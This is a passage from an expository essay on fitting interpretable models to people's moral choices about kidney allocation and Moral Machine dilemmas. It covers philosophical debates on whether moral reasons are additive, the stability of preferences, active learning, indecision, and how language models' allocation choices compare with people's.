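Cousins and colleagues examine one member of the smaller group, P4, and list what a reader would learn from each model of P4's choices.

| What the model reveals about P4 | Linear model | Decision tree | Two-step model |
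|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents and drinking matter most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past crimes hardly matter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Life gained matters only for patients without dependents | No | Yes | Yes |
| The first dependent matters much more than the second | No | Yes | Yes |
| Life gained and drinking sometimes have cutoffs | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | 76% | 70% | 78% |

The tree is the least accurate of the three, but it shows two patterns that the linear model misses. Someone choosing between the tree and the linear model on accuracy alone would pick the linear model and conclude that P4 cares about every extra decade of life.

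The two better models differ by only two percentage points, or two or three answers in each test. To decide between them, researchers could ask P4 to choose between two patients who each have one child and the same record of drinking and crime, but one would gain 30 years and the other 10. The linear model predicts that P4 will choose the patient who would gain more, while the two-step model predicts no clear preference. A few such questions would provide better evidence about P4's reasoning than hundreds of random ones. Even then, the two-step model might match P4's answers without describing how P4 reasons, and Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still need to test how well people understand and trust it.

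### Why the wrong weights predict well

Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone fitted models to moral dilemmas. In 1960, Paul Hoffman described weighted-sum models of clinicians' judgments as "paramorphic". He took the word from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula can match a clinician's judgments without reproducing how the clinician reached them.

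Cousins and colleagues cite a 1979 article by Robyn Dawes as evidence that simple models predict human responses well. Dawes wrote about "improper" linear models, whose weights aren't chosen to best fit the data. The simplest kind weights every feature equally and can predict surprisingly well if each feature counts in the right direction.

For example, suppose three features each favour either patient A or patient B, and a person gives them weights of 4, 3 and 2. No feature outweighs the other two together, so this person always chooses the patient who is ahead on at least two, and a model with equal weights predicts every choice. If another person looks only at the first feature, the same model mispredicts them only when the other two features both oppose the first. That happens in 2 of the 8 possible patterns, so if the patterns are equally common, the model still matches 75 percent of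 this person's choices even though its weights and process are both wrong.

Equal weights also do well when the sizes of the differences vary. Suppose the features are scaled so that typical differences between patients are the same size, and a person's true weights are 3, 2 and 1. If the differences are equally likely to point in any direction, equal weights lead to the same choice as the true weights 88 percent of the time. Keeping the correct sizes but reversing the sign of the smallest weight lowers the agreement to 83 percent, so getting the direction of a minor feature wrong does more damage here than ignoring the relative importance of all three.

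A wrong model's errors are mostly on pairs in which strong considerations conflict. These pairs are few, so they have little effect on an average over random pairs, even though a hospital would most want help with them.

### Using a neural network to improve a simple model

The Moral Machine has enough answers for a flexible model to find patterns that a simple one misses. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) trained each model on 80 percent of about 12.5 million answers and tested it on the rest. Each answer was a choice between two groups of pedestrians in the path of an empty car.

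A model that gave every character the same weight predicted only 57.1 percent of choices. With equal weights, a dog counts as much as a girl, and a choice between one man and one boy is a tie. Giving each of the 20 characters a separate weight raised accuracy to 73.2 percent, and adding penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally raised it to 76.3 percent. A neural network with the same information reached 77.4 percent.

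Agrawal and colleagues examined the dilemmas in which the network predicted much better than the weighted sum. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally, a cat is crossing legally, and the car has to swerve to save the woman. About 78 percent of people saved her. The network predicted 80 percent, but the weighted sum predicted 41 percent because the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving outweighed her advantage over the cat. In another dilemma, 11 percent of people saved a man rather than a boy, while the weighted sum predicted 42 percent and the network 10 percent. People seemed to treat choices between a human and an animal, or between old and young, as special cases where the traffic rules mattered less.

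The researchers added six features for types of dilemma, including men against women and larger groups against smaller ones. The website's designers had used these types to construct the dilemmas, without telling visitors. The improved model predicted 77.1 percent of choices, almost as many as the network, and was still a short list of weights. The remaining errors suggested further features. For example, people favoured humans over animals much less strongly when all the humans were criminals.

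With these features, a group's score now depends on the alternative. The woman gets a bonus when the alternative is a cat, but not when it is another person. This conflicts with the first three axioms of Cousins and colleagues, which imply that each group has a single score. It doesn't prove that any individual violates the axioms, because Agrawal and colleagues pooled everyone's answers. If each person's scores are consistent but differ from other people's, the pooled percentages can be impossible to fit with a single set of scores.

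The neural network overtook the weighted sums only with more than about 100,000 answers, and the weighted sums did very well with as many answers as a large laboratory experiment collects. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a similar pattern in research on choices between gambles. Models by psychologists and economists tended to win a 2015 competition with 90 training pairs of gambles. Fairly generic machine learning did better in a later competition with 210 pairs, and with about 10,000 pairs an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory. A mixture of the classic theories then matched the network with far less data. Each kidney model of an individual person had only a few hundred answers, which may be too few for a neural network to show any advantage.

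### Why 90 percent is not better than 77 percent

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on Moral Machine answers. It has two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers and predicted 77.1 percent of choices. The models of Agrawal and colleagues scored about the same, but on a different test. Goel and colleagues used answers only from visitors who had completed the website's survey, and tested the transformer on 1.7 million dilemmas absent from the training data. Agrawal and colleagues used only dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians, and their training data may have included other people's answers to a test dilemma. Goel and colleagues compare their transformer only with other sizes of the same network, so a weighted sum might do better or worse on their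 test.

The gap between 77 percent for the Moral Machine and 90 percent for kidneys is even less informative, because the Moral Machine models predict the answers of many people. Suppose 90 percent of people choose the left side in one dilemma and 60 percent do in another. A model with no information about the individual respondent can average at most 75 percent accuracy, by predicting "left" both times. A model of one person avoids this limit, but its accuracy is still limited because people sometimes change their answers to the same question.

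A model's accuracy also depends on the share of easy questions. If one patient is better on every feature in half of the pairs, any sensible model will get nearly all of those right. A model that predicts 80 percent of the hard pairs correctly would then score about 90 percent overall, but 80 percent in a survey with only hard pairs. Accuracies are therefore comparable only when the models predict the same answers to the same questions.

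### Language models and kidneys

A large language model can answer a question about two patients without training on people's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several language models from 2024 and 2025 the same questions people had answered in earlier surveys. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority. They often disagreed with the majority about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents.

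The researchers also used the 28 pairs of patient profiles from the kidney exchange survey. Every model agreed with people about the two highest and the two lowest profiles, but they combined the features differently. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People usually did too, but they preferred a healthy 70-year-old light drinker to a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. These language models behaved as if they ranked the features in a strict order of priority, while people seemed to weigh the features against each other.

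The models' answers also varied less than people's. About 17 percent of human answers went against the majority on a question, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of answers from each model. When the options included a coin flip, people chose it much more often than the models did. Yet the models' choices were not always stable. Describing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 5 of 14 questions, all of which involved dependents. The same change had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

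Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller language models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on ten later choices by each person. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from between 54 and 58 percent, only slightly better than guessing, to between 69 and 77 percent. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, reached 76.7 percent. A decision tree trained only on the same choices reached 77.6 percent, and a small neural network reached 76.6 percent. A language model with 14 billion parameters therefore had no advantage over a tree on a problem with three features. Trees had come last in the comparison by Cousins and colleagues, but here one tree could learn from everybody's answers.

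Fine-tuning also led the models to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of those flips were in cases where the person had made a choice. The models also failed to flip a coin in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped one. A model can therefore roughly match how often people are undecided without identifying the cases they find difficult.

Models that agree with people on one moral question may disagree with them on another, even about the same patients. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 more recent language models, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models read about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. People and models gave nearly the same average rating of responsibility for such behaviour, at 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point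 scale. But 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient without this history, while most of the models nearly always chose at random. The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

This readiness to randomise seems to contradict the earlier finding that language models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the question. The two patients in their study differed only in past behaviour, and rewording the random option didn't change the result. They don't claim that the human answer is right, and a hospital that rejects blame as a basis for treatment might prefer the models' answer. But a developer who checked only the responsibility ratings would have expected the models to allocate kidneys as people do.

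### What a readable model adds

In these studies, readable models lose little or no accuracy, and people can still adjust their weights or cutoffs by hand. Goel and colleagues hope for similar control over their transformer, and suggest correcting its bias against criminals in the part of the network where they located it. This may be difficult, because when they switched off 45 artificial neurons that seemed to calculate each group's moral score, the network's agreement with that score fell only from 92.1 to 90.8 percent. Most of the calculation apparently happens elsewhere or has backups.

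Unlike weights and curves, language models can give an explanation in ordinary sentences. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning that some models had written before choosing at random. In most of it, the models wrote that the patient was responsible but then cited fairness or equal treatment. Such text is useful for finding objections. But like people's reports about themselves, it may give a plausible reason that didn't produce the choice, whereas a weight or cutoff in a readable model does determine the result.

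The models become harder to read as they become more faithful. The linear model for the larger kidney group has five weights, while a two-step model that uses obesity as its context can have 20 curves, one for each of the other four features at each of five levels of obesity. Few participants would want to study that many. It would be easier to show people the pairs on which two models of their choices disagree, as in the food donation study. P4 could then say whether ten or thirty more years of life should matter when both patients have a child.

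## Can moral considerations be added up at all?

A weighted sum predicted about 90 percent of people's choices between kidney patients, but that doesn't show that moral considerations can be added up. People might be adding considerations that they ought to combine in some other way. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Brown's *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020) illustrates the warning with a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individuals.

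### Kagan's argument

Much of the later debate concerns two stories that James Rachels told in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The two cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
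2. The two men behave equally badly.
3. If a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally.

Shelly Kagan (1988) attacked the third step in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that this step depends on the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. In a sum, changing only one factor always changes the total by the same amount. If moral status isn't a sum, killing could make no difference in the bathroom case and a great difference in others.

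One of his objections is that other pairs give the opposite result. Suppose a driver is rushing five dying people to hospital. In one case, she drives over a man who is trapped on the only road. In the other, she passes without stopping to help a man who will die unless she does. Most people would find the first much worse. By Rachels's method, this pair would prove that killing is worse than letting die, although the bathroom pair would prove that it isn't.

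Kagan also asked why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied. Suppose killing tripled the wrongness of a death. Killing someone would then be far worse than letting them die if letting them die was already seriously wrong, but no worse if the death wronged nobody, as perhaps when the victim of an attempted murder kills the attacker in self-defense.

Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, does not give up the general conclusion. Hill accepts that different pairs prompt opposite intuitions but infers that at least one must be mistaken, whereas if Kagan is right, both can be correct. Frances Kamm questions the bathroom pair itself. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. The two men can therefore seem equal on one question but not on another.

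Researchers who vary one feature at a time in a survey take the same step as Rachels. Suppose respondents compare two 50-year-olds who are alike except that one has a child, and most choose the parent. That result is about 50-year-olds who are otherwise alike. A researcher who turns it into a weight and applies it to 20-year-olds, or to patients with only days to live, assumes that moral status is a sum. Likewise, the patients in Hosseini and colleagues' study differed only in past drinking, smoking or drug use, so the study doesn't show how much this behaviour would count against a parent of three.

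Surveys that vary many features together can do better, but only if researchers fit a model that allows for interactions. A linear model gives a single weight for dependents, which is a kind of average over all the situations in the survey.

### Reasons that change with the case

Jonathan Dancy, another philosopher, defends a more general view called holism about reasons. He holds that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against the act. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you find out that they stole it from the library.

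Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give similar examples from kidney allocation. A short time on the waiting list might count less against a patient if other patients joined earlier only because they had better doctors. Poor quality of life after a transplant might matter less if the patient isn't to blame for the poverty behind it. Desert can even turn a reason for something into a reason against it. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious, which no single weight on happiness can represent.

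Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* uses John Horty's example about going for a run to show how to prove that adding up reasons can fail. Heat and rain are each a reason to stay in, but the heat is less unpleasant when it rains. Suppose you should run if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, but not if it is only one of them. Score each factor as 1 if present and −1 if absent, give heat the weight h and rain the weight r, and say that you should run if the weighted sum is at least zero. The sum must then be negative both on a hot, dry day, when it is h − r, and on a cool, wet day, when it is r − h. Each of these sums is the negative of the other, so no choice of weights can make both negative.

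The same arithmetic causes trouble in simpler cases. In some cases either of two factors is enough to justify an act, while in others both are needed. Keeling's model has to treat a tie between the weights as enough to justify the act in the first kind of case but not in the second, and no fixed rule about ties allows both. A statistician would add a constant to move the cutoff between cases, but Keeling argues that no plausible modification fixes the philosophical model.

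Defenders of addition can reply that these examples describe the reasons too crudely. Heat and rain matter because they make running uncomfortable. If the model uses discomfort as the feature instead, it always counts against the run, and its weight can stay the same. Keeling accepts that this reply may work for examples like Horty's. Although heat and rain interact, the more basic reasons behind them would still add up.

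The reply is harder to apply to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example of a parent convicted of child abuse. With a weight of 0.8 per dependent, five children add 4 points to the patient's score whether or not the patient abused them. A fuller description of the feature might be "children who would be worse off without this patient". Children who would be safer in another home then add nothing, and the weight can stay at 0.8. This description is better because it also explains why children count.

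But suppose another patient adopts two children to move up the list. The children would be worse off without their new parent, yet many people would refuse to reward the adoption. The description now has to exclude children whom the patient adopted to gain priority. Each further exception can go into the description in the same way, so the weight never has to change. If the description ends up as "dependents in circumstances where dependents count", the constant weight is guaranteed, but the feature is useless because someone would already have to know when dependents count in order to record it.

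Brown proves that an additive description is always available if the theorist may choose the parts freely. Suppose the four combinations of character and happiness have these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 1 |

They can be turned into sums by assigning numbers to four facts about a person: −5 for not being both virtuous and happy, 1 for not being both virtuous and unhappy, 5 for not being both vicious and happy, and 4 for not being both vicious and unhappy. Three of these facts are true of any person. For someone virtuous and happy, they are the last three, which add up to 1 + 5 + 4 = 10. The other totals also match. Brown concludes that in cases like this, additivity rules out almost nothing and so hardly matters.

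How a consideration is described matters a great deal in a linear utility model, because the researchers choose the features before they fit the weights and can't replace "happy" with "not both vicious and happy" for each awkward case. Holists and their opponents therefore have to give designers much the same advice, which is to look for a better feature or let the existing ones interact, though they disagree about whether the search would ever end.

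### Can a prohibition be a very large weight?

Some moral rules, which philosophers call constraints, seem to forbid an act instead of merely counting against it. For example, a surgeon may not take organs from a healthy, unwilling person, even to save several others. A designer could try to represent this rule with a huge penalty, but if the penalty for killing one person equals the loss of 1,000 lives, the model will still rate killing one to save 1,001 as the better choice.

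Many people accept that constraints give way at some point. Jeff McMahan, discussing a bombing raid that would kill innocent villagers, judges that saving about 17 innocent people for each one killed seems proportionate, even allowing for the difference between killing and letting die. A finite weight on killing fits this view. But a plain sum also adds up small harms. If one death counts as much as a million headaches, then the penalty of 1,000 deaths counts as much as a billion headaches, and preventing slightly more than a billion would justify the killing.

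An infinite penalty avoids this result but fails when harm is only probable. Suppose the test that confirms a donor's death is wrong once in 100,000 cases. The expected loss is still infinite, so surgeons could never remove an organ from anyone. With the finite penalty of 1,000 lives, the expected loss is 0.01 lives, and the benefit of two transplanted kidneys easily outweighs it. The finite penalty therefore handles risk sensibly, but only by treating the prohibition as one consideration to be weighed against others.

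A third possibility is to ignore any risk of killing below some cutoff, such as 1 percent. If the test were wrong in 0.9 percent of cases, the rule would allow each operation, but after 100 operations the chance that surgeons had killed at least one donor would be about 60 percent. Nobody who takes the constraint seriously would approve a plan with that risk.

Designers can also leave the prohibition out of the score and delete forbidden options before scoring. The prohibition then holds however many people, or headaches, are at stake. Designers still have to decide how likely a violation must be before they delete an option.

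Rights raise a further problem, because consent changes what an act is. Giving up a kidney willingly is generous, but taking one from an unwilling person is assault. An earlier version of *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* quotes an argument by Warren Quinn that begins with a person trapped on a road, like the man in the driver's way. If others may kill him whenever they would gain more than he would lose, the balance of gains and losses decides what happens to his body, and he has no real say in it. Quinn thinks that something belongs to a person only if their say over it "can override the greater needs of others". The entry objects that this shows only that people need some protected area of choice, not why rights against harm should have this protection when rights to be helped do not.

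Quinn also gives an example that suggests a right needs more than one number. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep ordinary citizens out, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse. The amount of good needed to justify infringing a right is therefore different from the badness of infringing it without justification, and a single weight for unlawful entry would conflate the two.

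### Turning constraints into outcomes

Some philosophers, including Douglas Portmore, argue that even constraints can fit into a ranking of outcomes, an approach called consequentializing. For example, a constraint might forbid you to kill one person even to stop two other people from each committing a murder. If all killings are equally bad, one killing is better than two and the constraint seems irrational. Consequentializers instead rank the outcomes relative to you, so that an outcome in which you kill one person is worse than one in which others kill two.

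Following the rule then produces the best outcome in your ranking. If the rule also forbids you to kill one person today to prevent yourself from killing two tomorrow, the ranking has to depend on time too. You can adjust the ranking for other rules in the same way until the new theory permits and forbids the same acts as the old one. Portmore wants to keep common moral judgments while preserving the attractive idea that people should bring about whatever outcome they have most reason to prefer.

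Even if this works, it only produces a ranking of whole outcomes, which at most supports giving each option a score. It doesn't show that moral considerations add up, because a ranking can be full of exceptions and interactions between them.

The main objection is that the method gets the explanation wrong. The man trapped on the road would complain about what the driver is doing to him, which has little to do with how she ranks outcomes in which she is a killer. If a defender answers that she should rank those outcomes low because of his right, then the right is the explanation and the ranking adds nothing to it. Critics also doubt that "better relative to me" has a clear meaning distinct from "better for me" and "better in my opinion". And if nearly any moral theory can be rewritten in this form, the fact that a particular theory can be is no evidence for it.

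### The same verdict for different reasons

The objection about explanation also applies to learned scores. McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes two ways in which killing someone against their will might be permissible. The killing may wrong an innocent victim but be necessary to avert a disaster, or the person may have acted in a way that makes killing them no violation of their rights. A model that outputs only "permissible" treats these cases alike, although only the innocent victim is wronged.

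Past drinking, which can count as evidence that a new kidney won't last or as grounds for blame, is a more ordinary example. In a survey without survival estimates, two respondents who count it for these different reasons could make identical choices and get identical weights. They would disagree as soon as the facts changed:

| New information | Drinking as evidence | Drinking as grounds for blame |
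|---|---|---|
| Doctors have an accurate survival estimate | No longer counts separately | Still counts |
| Drinking did not cause the disease | Counts if it still threatens the new kidney | No longer counts |
| A new drug protects kidneys from alcohol | No longer counts | Still counts |

A hospital that had learned only the weight wouldn't know whether to remove it after the drug came into use. It also couldn't give a rejected patient an adequate reason. "Your drinking lowered your score by two points" doesn't explain why drinking should affect the score. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people expected AI tools to justify moral decisions to the same extent as humans. Researchers could tell the two respondents apart by stating both the survival estimate and the cause of the disease in the questions, but they would first have to think of the possible reasons.

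People who hold different moral theories can also accept the same weight for different reasons. A utilitarian might accept it because using it does the most good, and a contractarian because everyone could agree to it. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, denies that utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory, as people ordinarily understand them, are rival answers to the same questions.

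### Why should learned weights have authority?

Even if a model captured a community's reasons as well as its choices, it would still be unclear why the community's opinion should settle moral questions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer with a version of ideal observer theory, according to which people are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if informed, rational and impartial observers would disapprove of it. Survey respondents are not ideal observers, so the researchers propose to predict what respondents would say if they were.

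Their model for this is an argument by Thurgood Marshall, a United States Supreme Court justice. He claimed that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and would find it unacceptable if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming this hypothesis. They also argue that such corrections apply standards people already accept, rather than an outsider's values, since people criticise one another's moral judgments as ignorant, confused or biased.

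To correct for ignorance, researchers would give different groups different amounts of information. Suppose 60 percent of one group rank a patient lower because of "skin cancer in remission", but only 35 percent do in a group told that the prognosis is excellent. The difference estimates how many of the first group's judgments depended on not knowing the prognosis, and the model can use the informed group's figure.

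They would correct for confusion by showing respondents patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a feature carries great weight only when patients differ in nine, the respondent may have been overwhelmed. They would correct for bias by hiding features such as race from respondents. Their check for indirect racial bias still requires data on race, so race can't be removed from the system entirely.

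Correcting for confusion conflicts with holism. If Dancy is right, a feature can properly gain or lose importance when other facts are known, and a respondent whose judgment changes when shown nine features instead of three may be seeing the case more clearly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that confusion may be hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. An algorithm that treated every such change as an error would remove judgments that a linear model already fails to represent.

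Deciding what counts as a correction also takes moral judgment. Suppose respondents change their minds after seeing photographs of a patient's children. The photographs may have helped them grasp what the patient's death would mean, or may have distracted them from a competing patient whose children nobody photographed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that an informed judgment is better if the new information is relevant and respondents see it as relevant, but this doesn't settle whether the photographs are relevant.

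Someone who denies that opinion settles moral questions can accept all the corrections and still object that informed, calm and impartial people may disagree about how much fault matters, or may agree on something false. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that ideal observers can be wrong, and that no survey can establish which features should count. But nobody can measure how reliable corrected opinion is as evidence, because there is no agreed standard to check it against.

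If ideal observers would refuse to rank patients by wealth, they presumably have reasons, such as that a rich patient has no greater claim to live. Those reasons, rather than the observers' agreement, would make the ranking wrong. A hospital that knows the reasons can give them to patients directly, but without them it has only a prediction about what other people would think.

Learned weights might instead get their authority from democracy, since people have some right to a say in the institutions they pay for. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their method "artificial improved democracy", but the improvement weakens its claim to be democratic. The more the software corrects people's answers, the less the result reflects what they said, and a respondent whose answer it reversed could fairly deny having supported the policy. This matters less for the surgeon who compares a 3 a.m. decision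 with a model of his own judgments, because the model corrects only his opinions and he can overrule it.

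## Do single choices between two options reveal stable moral preferences?

People's answers have to express views they really hold, whether learned weights get their authority from informed opinion or from democracy. Most surveys ask each question once, so researchers can't tell whether a respondent would answer differently a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people to make the same choices between kidney patients on up to ten days over two weeks.

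### The same patients on different days

Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and the features each time so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. They designed three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. They ran the experiment twice, with different features, and analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

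On the easy pairs, people chose their usual patient at least 99 percent of the time on average. On the three difficult pairs in the second study, they chose the other patient 12 to 14 percent of the time. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent across both studies. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

The chance that a second survey would contradict the first is higher than these percentages. Suppose someone picks patient A on nine days and patient B on one, departing from their usual choice 10 percent of the time. If researchers asked on only two random days out of those ten, they would have a 20 percent chance of getting different answers.

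Wrong clicks probably explain little of this. People in the second study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people took longer over their unusual answers. On one difficult pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. The number of differences between the patients didn't matter much either. The three difficult pairs differed on all five features, but so did one easy pair.

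The closeness of the two patients' scores mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear model to each person's answers and found that people changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores on the difficult pairs). The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern, since it gives two patients with similar scores nearly equal chances of being chosen. Changed answers on close pairs are therefore not evidence against the idea that people use weights, but they do mean that we can learn little about a person from a single answer to a hard question.

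The researchers also tested whether people's overall way of deciding changed between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often the models of two sessions would choose the same patient, across all possible pairs. The table gives the averages for random forests.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
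| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated person who follows fixed rules | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People appear to agree with themselves only about six percentage points more than they agree with strangers, but the two figures rest on different amounts of data. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only 60 answers each. A model based on so few answers makes many chance errors, which is why even the simulated person, whose preferences were fixed, reached only 88 percent.

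Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 88 percent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. A simpler explanation might be that people sometimes make mistakes. The simulated person makes none, so a real person with constant preferences and occasional mistakes would also fall below 88 percent.

### Error or change of mind?

Suppose two respondents see the same pair of patients twice in each of five sessions. One patient has dependents (D) and the other has waited longer (W).

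| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's choices | D, D | D, D | D, D | W, W | W, W |
| Ben's choices | D, W | W, D | D, D | W, D | D, W |

Anna and Ben both choose the patient with dependents six times out of ten, so they are equally stable by Boerstler and colleagues' measure. But Anna seems to have changed her mind after the third session, so a model of her should follow her latest answers. Ben contradicts himself within four of the five sessions, so his latest answers are no better a guide than his first, and a model of him should treat the case as close to a tie.

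In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities with a larger group, 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each patient had eight features. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to two different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

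The researchers split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. This split counts half of any sample as unstable on each measure, however consistent its members are. The two largest groups were the 147 people stable on both measures and the 153 unstable on both.

People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those who were unstable on both measures kept using many features, and the fitted importance of each one changed a lot. The researchers report that this change grew strongly over the sessions, but their measure is a running total, so it can't go down and would grow even for someone whose fitted weights varied only by chance.

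The prediction errors are better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on one session of a person's answers and tested it on later sessions. Among people who were unstable on both measures, the errors increased with the number of questions since training, and the increase was clear for three of the four sessions used. Constant noise would increase the errors equally after 20 questions and after 200. So these people either drifted towards a different way of deciding or became less careful.

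A designer should respond differently to each explanation:

| Why the answers change | What to train the model on |
|---|---|
| People get tired and fall back on one feature | Earlier answers |
| People simplify because they have worked out what matters | Later answers |
| People haven't formed a view yet | Answers to further questions, once their view has settled |
| People think each case through afresh | Current answers, after showing people where they contradict themselves |
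| People answer partly at random | All the answers, with a method that tolerates errors |

The first two rows look the same in the data because in both, a person gradually uses fewer features. The designer has to decide whether the early or the late answers reflect the person's real preferences. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this, even over several sessions, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

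### When well-chosen questions stop helping

Unstable answers are a particular problem for active learning. If the respondent no longer holds the view behind the earlier answers, the software will keep choosing questions that suit the old view.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, measured the harm from such complications with simulated respondents who answered up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with two other methods. One picks a pair that the current model scores almost equally. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the pair whose answer should give the most information about the respondent's weights. Without complications, both methods did better than random questions.

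The simulated respondents then changed their preferences partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one or by switching to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and did better than random questions again, often within 20 questions. With ten features and a change after question 20 or 30, both methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. The simulated learner gave old and new answers equal weight, so a learner that discounted old answers might recover sooner.

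Choosing the questions also helped less when the learner used the wrong class of model. When respondents followed a small decision tree but the learner fitted weights, it helped slightly with many features and not at all with few. It still helped when respondents used a few feature interactions, or when the survey left out only a few of the features they cared about, but the advantage disappeared as the mismatch grew.

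The effect of noise depended on its source. Some simulated respondents had fixed weights but misjudged the difference between the two scores, which mostly affects close cases. For these respondents, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even when the errors were large. Other respondents drew different weights for every question, like someone who cares more about dependents on some days than on others. For them, both methods lost most of their advantage unless the variation was small.

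The hospital policy study doesn't contradict these results, even though its participants more often preferred the policy based on chosen questions. They finished in a few minutes, which left little time for their views to change. A survey must run over several days to detect changes of mind, which makes it more vulnerable to the problem.

### What does "I can't decide" mean?

Some changed answers may come from people who had no preference but had to pick someone. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 15 questions about kidney patients to a group of 62 people who could choose to flip a coin and a group of 60 who could not. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30 percent. Language models rarely choose a coin flip on similar questions.

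In the experiment, undecided people did not pick at random when forced to choose, so researchers can't assume that their answers cancel out. The table shows how often people chose the patient with more votes on each question.

| Group and method of counting | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin allowed, each flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77% |
| Coin not allowed | 83% |
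| Coin allowed, flips left out | 89% |

The middle figure would be about 77 percent if undecided people chose at random when forced, and close to 89 percent if they chose as decided people do. The actual figure fits about 71 percent of the people who wanted to flip a coin choosing the more popular patient when they couldn't flip one. Many of them therefore leaned one way, though not strongly enough to want to decide.

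How a vote counts undecided people can determine who wins. McElfresh and colleagues imagine 16 people who must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 to 6. When the same people may abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. If each undecided person counts as half a vote for each side, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5.

They turn several explanations of indecision into formulas. The most familiar explanation is that the options are too similar. In this model, the score for choosing A is A's lead over B, the score for choosing B is the negative of that lead, and the score for flipping a coin is a fixed threshold. A three-way version of the logistic formula converts these scores into probabilities. The original kidney patients had scores of 3.9 and 3.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the three responses score 0.5, −0.5 and 0.3, so the person chooses A 46 percent of the time, chooses B 17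 percent of the time and flips a coin 37 percent of the time. If A's lead were 3 points, the chance of a coin flip would drop to 6 percent.

Other people may be undecided because both options are bad, or because both are too good to turn down. A fourth explanation is conflict, where each patient is better on some important feature. In that model, a person decides readily only if one patient is better on every feature by some margin. For completeness, McElfresh and colleagues also include a model in which people are undecided when the options are very different.

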